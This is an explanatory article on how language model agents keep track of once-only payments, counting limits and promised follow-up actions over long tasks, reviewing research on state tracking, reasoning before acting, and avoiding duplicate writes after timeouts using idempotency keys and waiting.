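# How language model agents keep track of once-only commitments and counting obligations over long tasks

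## Rules that depend on what an agent has already done

A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until it has finished a task. Many of the rules an agent has to follow concern single actions, and software can check them by looking at the action alone. Other rules depend on what the agent has already done. For example, "Pay each invoice once" allows a payment on Monday but forbids an identical one on Tuesday, so software cannot check Tuesday's payment without a record of Monday's. Software also needs a record of the agent's past to check rules that limit how often it may do something, or that require it to do something later because of what it did or said earlier.

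### The loop, the context and the trace

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software called the harness combines the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to carry out an operation such as reading a file, sending an email or charging a card. The harness performs the operation, appends the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

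An agent's context is the text the model can read at a given step. Its trace is the ordered record of its actions and their results. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) also include the messages on both sides in the trace, but leave out the model's private reasoning because an outside observer cannot rely on seeing it. In a short task, the context contains the whole trace. In a long task, it often does not. Some products deliberately keep the two separate. For example, the hosted agents in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* record everything that happens in an append-only log stored outside the context, and the harness can fetch parts of that log when needed.

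### Forty invoices

Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department can open invoices, look up suppliers, make payments, ask the finance manager for approval and send email. On Monday it receives 40 invoices and an instruction to pay each of them once. It may make at most three large payments (above $10,000) on its own authority. Every large payment after those needs its own fresh approval from the finance manager. The agent has also promised to email the supplier who sent invoice 17 when the payment has gone out.

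A person could easily keep track of this on paper. It is harder for an agent, first because a language model keeps no state between calls, a limitation that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses. Any information about earlier payments must be in the text the model currently receives or available through a tool it decides to use. Codex therefore resends the whole conversation with each request, and the text keeps growing. If each invoice takes four tool calls, the agent has made 160 by the end, and the conversation contains a request and a result for each one.

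Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. To stay under this limit, some harnesses replace the conversation with a summary, which engineers call compaction, and some delete the results of old tool calls. The Anthropic guide describes such deletion as one of the safest ways to save space, because an agent rarely needs the raw result of a call it made long ago. That is reasonable for a file the agent has finished with, but the raw result of a payment call may be the agent's only evidence from the tool itself that the money left the account. Anthropic's description of its hosted agents is more cautious, and says it is hard to know in advance which parts of a context later steps will need. The problem is worse when work runs over several sessions. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem*, Anthropic's engineers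 describe each new session as one that "begins with no memory of what came before".

A larger window would solve only part of this. The guide also describes "context rot", in which models recall text less accurately as the amount of it grows, some gradually and some faster. Even a complete trace only lists events, such as the payment of invoice 4, then an approval, then the payment of invoice 11. The agent has to work out from these how many large payments it may still make, and that number changes as it goes.

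### Checking an action against a history

A company might tell its agent never to email anyone outside the company. A program can enforce this rule by checking only the recipient's address, because the agent's earlier actions don't affect whether an email is allowed.

A rule gives a verdict V(h, a), either "allowed" or "forbidden", on each action a that an agent proposes, given the trace so far, h. The rule is checkable on the action alone if V(h, a) = V(h′, a) for every action a and every pair of traces h and h′. It is history-dependent if two possible traces lead to different verdicts on at least one action. "Never email outsiders" is checkable on the action alone, but "Pay each invoice once" is history-dependent, because paying invoice 23 is allowed if the trace contains no such payment and forbidden if it does. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, takes history into account by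 appending the proposed call to the sequence of earlier calls and permitting it only if the longer sequence is the beginning of some sequence that the policy allows. Several formal languages exist for writing such policies.

A well-formed call can still be forbidden. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) treats form and permission as separate questions, since permission may depend on earlier actions, on what the user has seen, or on whether the agent has already attempted the operation. Kekatos and colleagues make a similar point about security, noting that a transfer may be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it.

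Such rules are common in ordinary business policies. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) sorted the requirements in the written policies of three simulated customer-service desks by what one must read to check them. Only 15 of 121 could be checked from the contents of the tool call that would change a customer's record: 14 of 43 for the airline, none of 28 for the shop, and 1 of 50 for the telephone company, which was a 2 GB cap on a data top-up. The shop had none because its calls contain little more than an order number. Checking the other 106 requires the conversation, an earlier look-up, or both. Some of these depend only on the current state of a database, which software could look up again, but others clearly depend on what the agent has already done. The shop's agent may use the tool for exchanging items only once per order. The telephone company's agent may have at most one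 bill awaiting payment at a time, and must verify that a bill has gone through before telling the customer so.

### Once-only rules, counting obligations and commitments

A **once-only rule** requires that an action take effect at most once, or exactly once. If the bank rejects the agent's first attempt to pay invoice 23, the agent can try again without breaking the rule. But if the first payment went through and only the confirmation was lost, a second attempt pays the supplier twice. Sankar and colleagues use nearly the same case to explain why their rules need a history, noting that a policy may allow a change at most once even when the agent retries after an uncertain response.

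A **counting obligation** sets a minimum, a maximum or an exact number of actions or items. The limit of three large payments is a maximum. To apply it, the agent must know which payments count (those above $10,000 that had no approval of their own) and how many of them it has made. Some counts can also go down. For example, the number of unpaid bills falls whenever a customer pays one.

A once-only rule is arithmetically a counting obligation with the number set to one, but it is difficult for a different reason. "At most three" requires the agent to tally different payments, while "once" requires it to recognise when two requests are for the same payment. This is not always obvious, because two transfers of $480 to one supplier may settle two invoices or pay one invoice twice.

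A **commitment** is an action that one party owes another once a condition holds. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, adopt a definition from earlier work on software agents that writes a commitment as a tuple ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. A debtor x owes a creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless a release ρ ends the debt. In the promise about invoice 17, x is the agent, y is the supplier, φ is that the payment has gone out, and α is the email. Nobody specified δ, which is typical of promises made in conversation and makes it hard to tell whether the agent is late. The supplier could release the agent by saying that it has seen the money and needs no email. The commitment depends on history because the email is untrue before the payment, owed after it, and superfluous once the agent has sent it.

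### Prohibitions and duties

An agent breaks a prohibition by acting and a duty by failing to act. Both kinds of requirement occur among once-only rules, counting obligations and commitments. "At most once" is a prohibition, and "exactly once" adds a duty to act at least once. An agent that is required to make a payment exactly once but never pays breaks the duty without breaking the prohibition. It also stays within its limit on large payments, so any test that looks only for forbidden actions will miss the failure.

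Some duties exist from the start of a task, like the duty to pay all 40 invoices, while others arise from something the agent does. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*: a compliance officer who reads a regulated dataset must then log the access within 60 seconds, and a system that installs software on a production machine must then notify the head of security. They argue that the policy languages commonly used in industry handle permissions and prohibitions but have no proper construct for obligations like these. Paying invoice 17 likewise creates a new duty.

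A failure to act is not a proposed action, so the definition in terms of V(h, a) does not obviously cover duties. One way to include them is to treat stopping as an action. The agent stops by sending a final message, and the trace determines whether it may do so. For example, it may stop after making 40 payments and sending the supplier one email, but not after making only 39 payments. If a duty has a deadline, the rule can treat the passing of the deadline the same way.

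A ban on repeating an action is easier to enforce than an obligation to act. Basin et al. (2012) summarise a result by the computer scientist Fred Schneider that software which watches a program run and can halt it can enforce only policies whose violations happen at a definite point in the run. Paying invoice 23 a second time is such a violation. A promise to contact the supplier eventually, with no deadline, can still be kept as long as the agent is working, so the monitor never reaches a point where the promise has been broken. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) note in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* that, even with a deadline, this kind of monitor can block an action but cannot force one.

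### Four ways to fail

Suppose that the agent has broken one of its rules. Four different things may have gone wrong.

**The rule is no longer in context.** The limit on large payments was in a message from Monday morning. By the afternoon, the harness has replaced the early conversation with a summary that accurately lists the invoices paid so far but omits the limit. The agent no longer has the rule, so it makes a fourth large payment without approval.

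**The record of past actions is missing or wrong.** The agent sends the payment for invoice 23 and the bank moves the money, but the connection drops before a receipt arrives. The agent finds no payment in its context and pays again. An idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated request, is designed to prevent this. If the agent instead notes "paid" as soon as it sends the request, and the bank later rejects the payment, the supplier gets nothing.

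**The agent wrongly infers the present state from a complete record.** Suppose an agent pays invoice 12, the bank returns the money because the supplier has closed the account, and the supplier sends new details. All three events are in the agent's context, and together they show that the invoice is unpaid, but the agent finds the successful payment and moves on to invoice 13. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests this kind of inference. Its agent learns that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked, and must work that out from the full history in its context.

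**The agent records the correct state but does not act on it.** After paying invoice 17, the agent writes in its reasoning that the supplier is waiting for an email. It then processes invoices 18 to 40 and reports that everything is finished, without having sent the email. Researchers call this pattern the knowing-doing gap. Zhang and colleagues report an example from a simulated procurement project. An agent that did not reason before replying had an accurate checklist in its context, wrote that a step was already marked as done, and booked it again anyway.

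Papers do not always separate these failures. *LedgerAgent* (2026) puts "stale, missing, or incorrectly reconstructed state" under one heading, which combines the second and third. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run a business over many weeks, distinguishes failing to infer a state from inferring it but failing to act, and notes that poor final results alone do not show which happened. Similarly, a double payment of an invoice looks the same on the bank statement whichever failure caused it, but the fixes differ. Repeating the rule in every prompt will not help an agent that has lost the receipt, nor will a perfect ledger stop one that reads "paid" and pays again.

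### Why skill at single steps is not enough

A model may judge each payment well when it sees that payment alone with the relevant facts, and still break these rules over a long task. Part of the reason is that its context may not show what it has already done. Suppose that two traces, one with a payment of invoice 23 and one without, have been shortened to the same context. Because the model receives the same text in both cases, it is equally likely to pay, even though paying is wrong if the invoice has already been paid. Greater intelligence helps only if it leads the model to notice that information is missing and check with the bank before it acts.

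Repetition also makes an error more likely. If an agent handles each invoice correctly with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent, it gets all 40 right with probability 0.99^40, or about 67%. At 0.999 per invoice, that rises to about 96%. Assuming independence is a big simplification, because one bad summary can spoil many later decisions. The invoices also aren't equally hard, since the first requires no knowledge of the past and the fortieth may require knowledge of the other 39.

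Duties are also harder to check at the right time. When an agent is about to pay an invoice twice, there is a proposed payment to check. The promise to the supplier, however, falls due in the middle of other work, and the agent gets no message about it. After the agent pays invoice 17, the obvious next step is to open invoice 18, even if the promise is now due.

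## Working out the current state from a changing record

Often no single line of the record contains the current state, so an agent has to work it out by combining the events in its history. It can get the state wrong even with every event in context, as with the returned payment for invoice 12.

### A lock that keeps changing

Suppose an agent may move a file only while the file is unlocked. A background job occasionally switches a file between locked and unlocked. It reports which file it switched but not whether that file is now locked. In the table below, the agent can read the first column and must work out the other two.

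| Event in the record | alpha.log | beta.log |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message: alpha.log is locked, beta.log is unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| Job toggles beta.log | locked | locked |
| Job toggles alpha.log | unlocked | locked |
| Job toggles beta.log | unlocked | unlocked |
| Job toggles beta.log | unlocked | locked |

The only lock state recorded for beta.log is "unlocked", but the three toggles after it leave the file locked. An agent can work out the current state by taking the last stated value, s, and reversing it if the number of toggles since then, n, is odd. With 1 for locked and 0 for unlocked, the current value is (s + n) mod 2. An agent that misses one of the three toggles of beta.log gets the wrong answer. If it checks the lock directly, it gets a new starting value and can ignore everything earlier.

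The task would be much easier if each announcement gave the new value, because the agent would then need only the latest one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) formally separates updates that overwrite a value from updates that depend on the old value, such as toggles. It also measures the share of steps in a sequence where altering a value could change the final answer. The median share is 8% for overwrites and 76% for updates that depend on the old value.

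Models do not seem to keep a running tally as they read. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B descriptions of objects going in and out of seven boxes, then asked about one box. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations could detect with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in that box, but they could place the mentioned objects across all the boxes less than 30% of the time. The model apparently gathered the relevant facts only after it received the question. An agent that goes straight from a long history to a command, without writing out some steps first, therefore has to combine all the relevant facts at the last moment.

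### Reasoning before acting and keeping earlier reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi tested how much those written steps help. Their agent gives one command per turn in a file system with three log files and a report. It has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. The opening message gives the state of all four locks, and a background job toggles a random one after the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands. The agent can check a lock, but each check uses one of its eight turns. All observations and commands stay in context, and a program that replays them recovers the state of every lock exactly.

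The experiment separately varies whether the agent reasons before each command and how much of its earlier replies it can still read. The replies contain commands, short accompanying notes, and the longer reasoning. The violation rate is the share of move and delete attempts that target a locked file. The file system refuses these attempts, so they do no damage.

| Before each command | Kept from earlier replies | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
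|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasoning | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Reasoning | Commands and notes | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning | Commands, notes and reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from reasoning at the moment of action. In the eight-turn episodes, it lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 20.9 percentage points even though the harness deleted the reasoning after each turn. Keeping the reasoning lowered the rate by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. The agent completed the whole task in about three quarters of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so the lower rate did not come from attempting less. It also looked up fewer locks when it reasoned, about 1.6 per episode compared with 3.0.

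Keeping earlier reasoning did help in the sixteen-turn episodes, which had seven toggles. It cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, while keeping only the short notes made no difference. Mouseli and Moayedi did not test which feature of the longer episodes made the difference. Keeping earlier reasoning may also save work, since in the eight-turn episodes Qwen3-8B wrote less than half as much new reasoning per turn when it could read the old.

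Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B made 112 forbidden attempts on log files. In 106 of them, the file's last stated value was "locked" and nothing had toggled it since, so the agent had the correct answer in plain text and tried to move the file anyway. All of these attempts came after the first toggle, so the toggle announcements may have disrupted the agent's use of facts that had not changed. Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors too, which suggests that it also helps the agent apply the rule to a state it already has.

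### Notes that go out of date

Earlier notes help an agent that does not reason, as long as they are still true. On 400 saved decisions, keeping them reduced Qwen3-8B's violations from about 5 per 100 decisions to 1.5, and Qwen3.5-9B's from about 10 to 1. Part of the reduction came from acting less often. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 permitted moves of log files when it had its full earlier replies in context but did no new reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh with only its earlier commands kept.

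Mouseli and Moayedi then tested what happens when a correct note becomes wrong. They chose 75 points per model at which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and announced a toggle that locked it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases when it could read its notes, but in 10 when it could not. It moved the file in 36 cases when there was no toggle, so the announcement made little difference with the notes in context.

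Only the older model did worse with notes. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 17 cases with its notes and 20 without them. With both notes and new reasoning, it moved the file in one case and looked up the lock in 36.

Reasoning helped Qwen3-8B less. With its notes in context, it still moved the locked file in 21 cases. In all 21, the same file had been toggled earlier, and the agent wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. In 11 of them, it wrote that the file had been toggled "again". In a fresh run, numbering the announcements and adding a sentence to explain that each was a separate event halved these errors, from 26 to 13. This change to a tool's output is easy to make, but it had no clear effect on the agent that did not reason. The researchers had inserted most of the announcements in this experiment into saved histories, including those in all 21 errors.

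The agent also tends to favor the last written value when it only has to answer a question. Qwen3-8B without reasoning was almost always right about whether a file was locked if nothing had changed since the last stated value. After an odd number of toggles, it did worse than chance because it tended to repeat the old value.

### What the controls rule out

Reasoning adds text and computation, mentions the rules, and may also state which files are currently locked. To separate these effects, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and changed only what came between the history and the next command. With nothing there, Qwen3-8B targeted locked files in 49% of its attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in 40%. With the model's own reasoning there, the rates were 6% and 4%. These rates are for selected single decisions, so they are not comparable with those for whole episodes.

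Filler dots as long as the model's own reasoning left the rates at 47% and 40%, so extra text and processing before the command are not enough. Reasoning the model had written for a different episode did not help either: 23 of Qwen3-8B's 28 attempts targeted locked files, and Qwen3.5-9B's rate stayed at 40%. Reasoning is therefore unlikely to work just by making the agent more careful or reminding it of the task.

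The most informative control gives the agent an accurate table of every file's lock and location, which it would otherwise have to work out. With the table, the rates fell to 32% and 16%, still far above those with the model's own reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, however, the number of violations rose from 21 to 32. The model nearly stopped looking up locks and attempted more than twice as many moves, some of them on files that the table listed as locked, so missing facts cannot fully explain the violations.

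Another experiment shows how strongly the action depends on the reasoning. The researchers made pairs of histories in which one file started locked in one history and unlocked in the other, then was toggled once in both. They then swapped the reasoning between the two histories. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs with its own reasoning, and in 39 of them with reasoning written for the history in which the file was unlocked. Reasoning therefore helps only when it is correct. Qwen3.5-9B responded much less to this swap, although it followed swapped reasoning closely when no toggle was involved.

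### Larger and newer models

Mouseli and Moayedi repeated the main comparison on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Reasoning lowered the violation rate at every size, by 11.5 points for the largest. No one seems to have directly replicated the result on a frontier model, but related tests suggest which parts of it carry over.

Writing out steps helps models add up a series of changes. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, lists of three to seven changes to people's points and asked for one person's final total. The models' reasoning modes were off, and the whole list stayed in view. They answered 31.7% of the items correctly when they had to reply with just a number, and 88.0% when they could write out steps. On separate items in which each line assigned a new value, they scored about 90% without steps. Some of the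 56-point gap is probably due to a 16-token limit on the short replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 of 60 without steps and 60 of 60 with them, and on longer lists its short replies hit that limit every time.

Even models that reason can fail when the record is long enough. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, wrote warehouse and software-release logs in which 2,048 operations rotate items among 16 slots, then asked models what one slot held. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of output space on nine others. Both got all 40 right when the prompt listed the current contents instead of the log. In one failure, Opus 4.8 correctly traced a slot back through 210 moves, then misread a four-way rotation and never recovered.

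These logs are much harder to track than most business records. The same researchers found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always gave an item's current value after 256 earlier values, while GPT-4o with brief reasoning did so in 4 of 36 cases. In simulated purchasing and scheduling tasks with changing requirements, four reasoning models chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases, and nearly all the failures were unusable or missing answers rather than wrong decisions. Long chains of changes that each depend on the one before remain difficult. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* found the same pattern in more recent models. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 handled overwrites well, but their accuracy on updates that depend on the old value fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

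Guo and colleagues gave their models no tools. An agent that can run code could replay such a log with a short program, if it recognises the need to.

### Do agents need more memory?

The agent in the file-system experiment had the full record every time, so forgetting can't explain its failures, though it is a natural diagnosis when an agent repeats a payment or moves a locked file. A larger context window would have given it no new information. More notes would have helped while they were accurate, but might have made things worse once they were out of date.

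Keeping earlier reasoning can still help, however. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report by the models' developers, says that it improved results across agent benchmarks, especially in deep search and software engineering. *DeepTool* (2026) reports gains on all seven of its benchmarks, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found gains of about 2 to 5% on multi-turn tool use with Qwen3 models. But *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average results in three of four dialogue settings. Long searches and programming tasks produce plans and partial findings that stay valid for many steps, whereas a note about a lock's state is valid only until the next toggle. That difference may explain much of the disagreement, but none of these comparisons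 tested that explanation.

Storing the current state is more promising than storing old reasoning, if something reliable keeps the state up to date. On four pilot logs, GPT-5.6 Sol got every answer wrong from the full record, but all four right when Guo and colleagues inserted an accurate list of the contents before the last 512 operations. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, Tianhao Guo (2026) gave models a log of permissions granted, withdrawn and reinstated, and asked whether a service could act. The accuracy of open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters fell from 72–86% after 8 or 16 events to 48–55% after 256. Two reasoning-trained models of 32 billion parameters scored 96% and 98% when they could read the current state, but 58% and 59% when they had to apply the updates themselves. This favours leaving the updating to software, as some agents' checklists and ledgers do. That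 may not be enough on its own, because Qwen3-8B tried to move locked files even with a correct table in front of it.

The file-system study supports only a fairly narrow claim. It used two small open models from one developer, four files and at most sixteen turns, and never shortened the history. Earlier reasoning could matter more in a task of several hundred steps, where a summary may have replaced the original events. The agent was also told about every toggle. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a later observation makes a stored fact untrue without openly contradicting it, and finds that models often keep using the old fact. Sometimes the agent receives no sign of a change at all. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that databases and financial ledgers routinely change between an agent's visits, and that acting on an outdated memory can misdirect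 a payment. The agent can't detect such a change by reasoning over its record, so it has to look up the current value before it acts.

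## Avoiding duplicate payments when the outcome is unknown

An agent can usually look up the current state if it is unsure, but after a payment call fails, even an accurate look-up may not show whether it is safe to pay again. Suppose the agent sends the payment for invoice 23 and gets a timeout error. It then lists the account's payments and finds none for invoice 23. The payment may have failed, or the bank may still be about to make it.

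### What a timeout leaves open

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) described software that let a program on one computer run a procedure on another. If a call returned normally, the procedure had run exactly once. If the call failed, the procedure had run either once or not at all, and "the user is not told which".

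When a payment request times out, one of three things may have happened. The network may have lost the request before it reached the bank. The bank may have paid, but the network lost the acknowledgement. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the bank will pay when it arrives. The agent gets the same error in all three cases, but a second payment is correct only if the network lost the request.

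An agent can't rely on the network to catch a repeated payment request. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) points out that when an application repeats a request, the network carries two messages that look unrelated, so only the application can recognise the second as a duplicate.

Programmers distinguish several guarantees about how often a request takes effect. **At most once** means that the operation runs once or not at all. **At least once** means that it runs one or more times. **Exactly once** means that it runs one time. Lecture slides from the University of Washington define these guarantees by what a caller can conclude from the reply. If an at-most-once system reports failure, the operation may or may not have run. An exactly-once system never reports failure. An agent pays at most once if it never retries, and at least once if it retries until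 it gets a confirmation. An agent told to "pay each invoice once" has to meet both guarantees.

An operation is **idempotent** if repeating it with the same input causes no additional side effects, according to AWS's *Idempotency* documentation. Marking invoice 23 as "paid" is idempotent, but sending $480 to a supplier is not. Retrying an idempotent operation does no harm, so the system described in Oracle's *ONC+ RPC Developer's Guide* (2014) can offer only at-least-once calls, with procedures expected to be idempotent. An idempotency key makes a payment idempotent too, because the service answers a second request with the same key by returning the original result.

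### The LIMBO experiment

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how agents cope with unknown outcomes. Li built LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services (social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment). The agents did twelve kinds of task, such as charging several customers and then notifying the finance team, and each instruction ended by asking that every action happen exactly once. They could let simulated time pass or ask a human operator, who knew the true outcome and answered after 15 simulated minutes. At the end they submitted a report with a space for operations whose outcome they were unsure of.

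How easily an agent can check whether an action went through depends on the service. The billing service lists charges immediately, but a sent email can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, and one social platform has no list of posts. Only billing and one of the four social platforms accept idempotency keys.

LIMBO produces twelve kinds of fault, grouped here by what the agent receives.

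| Agent receives | What really happened | Safe recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The request never ran | Check, then send again |
| Timeout | The request ran, but its acknowledgement was lost | Check, then move on |
| Timeout | The request runs later, after 90 seconds or after 40 seconds to 2 hours | Send again with the same key, or ask the operator |
| Server error (HTTP 500) | The request ran, or it did not | Check, then send again only if needed |
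| Timeout on a batch | Half of the batch ran | Send only the missing items |
| Success | The transport delivered the request twice | Attach a key in advance |
| Clear refusal (four kinds, such as a rate limit) | The request did not run | Wait and retry, correct the request, or report the problem |

A program grades each episode using a ledger of everything the services did. A charge that the agent later refunded still counts as a duplicate, because the customer paid twice. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. Most episodes used a minimal harness, and the rest used one of three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent or OpenAI's Codex CLI.

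The simulated timeouts did not reveal whether the request had run. The agents' first actions after the timeout matched 87% of the time in pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the request had run, compared with 82% of the time in two runs of the same episode.

### Where the agents succeeded and failed

Duplication rates depend heavily on the type of fault. The six frontier models duplicated only 0.5% of writes whose acknowledgement was lost, because they nearly always checked before sending again. They duplicated 8% when a server error hid a successful write, 56% when the original request was still in flight, and 74% when the transport delivered a request twice. In the table, the first column of figures combines lost acknowledgements, misleading server errors and half-finished batches. The first six models listed are the frontier group.

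| Model | Fault that a check can settle | Request still in flight | Request delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

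The last column barely varies because an agent has no reason to react to a success message. If the transport delivers an email request twice and the mail service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the recipient gets two emails whatever the agent does next.

Even careful agents duplicated actions when an earlier request was still being processed. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 published a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find its own, published again and finished the task. The first post then appeared, 90 seconds after the original request.

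All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before sending again produced a duplicate, nearly always on services whose lists update late. Suppose a service sends an email 90 seconds after the request and shows it in the Sent folder 120 seconds later, at 210 seconds. An agent whose request times out at 30 seconds and who then waits the documented 120 seconds will check the folder at 150 seconds, find nothing and send a second copy, because it allowed for the lag in the list but not for the delay in sending.

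The agents weren't simply reckless. When the request had never run, they completed 99% of the tasks and duplicated only 0.6%.

### Making the check compulsory

When agents retry without checking whether the first attempt worked, software can check for them. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) put this software, called a wrapper, between a model and its tools. The wrapper sends each request with an idempotency key. If the reply is ambiguous, it pauses and checks for the intended result. If it finds the result, it reports success, and if the check is inconclusive, it checks again. It repeats the request, with the same key, only if the result is absent. A programmer has to define the result fully for each task, because a half-finished write may record an invoice without the right amount.

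They tested the wrapper in a simulator with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% for activating a customer's account, and from 76% to 20% for recording an invoice. The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because they prompted the unwrapped agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Each figure comes from only 25 runs.

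In a separate experiment, a version of the wrapper that checked but never retried had duplicates in about 20% of runs and completed about 80%, compared with 28% and 72% for the full wrapper. Retrying after the check therefore brought no visible benefit in that experiment, perhaps because each retry gave another fault a chance to occur.

Li rebuilt the check-then-retry step in LIMBO and found that it made little difference for models that already check. The share of faulty episodes completed without any duplicate went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol, stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, and rose from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash.

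### Why checking first cannot guarantee a single payment

Checking has a logical limit. For example, an agent might send a $480 payment to a bank that accepts no idempotency keys, then check whether the payment went through before retrying.

| Time | If the network lost the first request | If the first request is still in flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent sends $480 for invoice 23 | The agent sends $480 for invoice 23 |
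| 30 s | Timeout | Timeout |
| 35 s | The agent finds no payment in the list | The agent finds no payment in the list |
| 40 s | The agent sends $480 again and the bank pays | The agent sends $480 again and the bank pays |
| 90 s | Nothing happens | The first request arrives and the bank pays |
| Total paid | $480 | $960 |

Until 90 seconds, the agent sees the same thing in both columns, so it can't retry in one and hold back in the other. Li proves that every policy based only on observations has this problem. Let t₀ be the time of the timeout, T the longest the policy takes after t₀ to finish the job, and λ the lag before a completed payment appears in the list. The proof has four steps.

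1. Suppose the network lost the request. The policy can complete the task only by sending it again, so it does this no later than t₀ + T.
2. Now suppose that the bank will execute the original request at t₀ + δ, where δ is greater than T + λ. Every look-up before the retry gives the same answer as in step 1.
3. A policy that acts only on what it observes must therefore retry here too.
4. The bank executes both the retry and the original request, and the supplier receives two payments.

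In the table, T is 10 seconds, δ is 60 seconds and λ is zero. A slower policy would avoid this duplicate but would still pay twice if the delay were long enough. The agent can rule out duplicates only by accepting that it may not finish the job, for example by leaving the payment unresolved or asking someone who can see the bank's queue. In 84 of LIMBO's in-flight episodes, the agents never resent the request, and in about 99% of these every action took effect exactly once.

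An accurate list of payments can still change, because an older request may still be in flight. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) therefore separates whether a query gives the correct current count from whether that count is final. *FinalityBench* (2026) tests the same problem with pairs of card payments. In both cases of a pair, four company systems show identical data and the authoritative status check returns "unknown", but one payment will settle and the other will fail. An agent that guesses does well on one case and badly on the other. But the cases are identical only at the moment of decision, so waiting or retrying with an idempotency key might still reveal a difference.

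*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified only if the service guarantees that the key on the retry blocks a second effect, or the evidence shows that the original attempt has ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. An empty list of payments is not enough to establish either condition.

### Waiting for late requests

Checking whether a payment went through before retrying works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. Suppose the bank processes or discards every request within 120 seconds and its payment list is always current. The agent can check at 120 seconds and safely pay again if the list is empty. If the list can lag by up to 180 seconds, the agent has to wait until 300 seconds to check. Few services document such a limit, and none of the services in LIMBO did.

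Li measured the drawbacks of waiting when the limit is a guess. Software held back each retry for a set time after the original request, plus any documented lag, and then checked the outcome. In one set of episodes, every delayed request ran after 90 seconds. In the other, delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours and had a heavy tail, meaning very long ones were uncommon but not negligible.

| Policy | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Exactly once, heavy-tailed delay | Mean episode time, heavy-tailed delay |
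|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |

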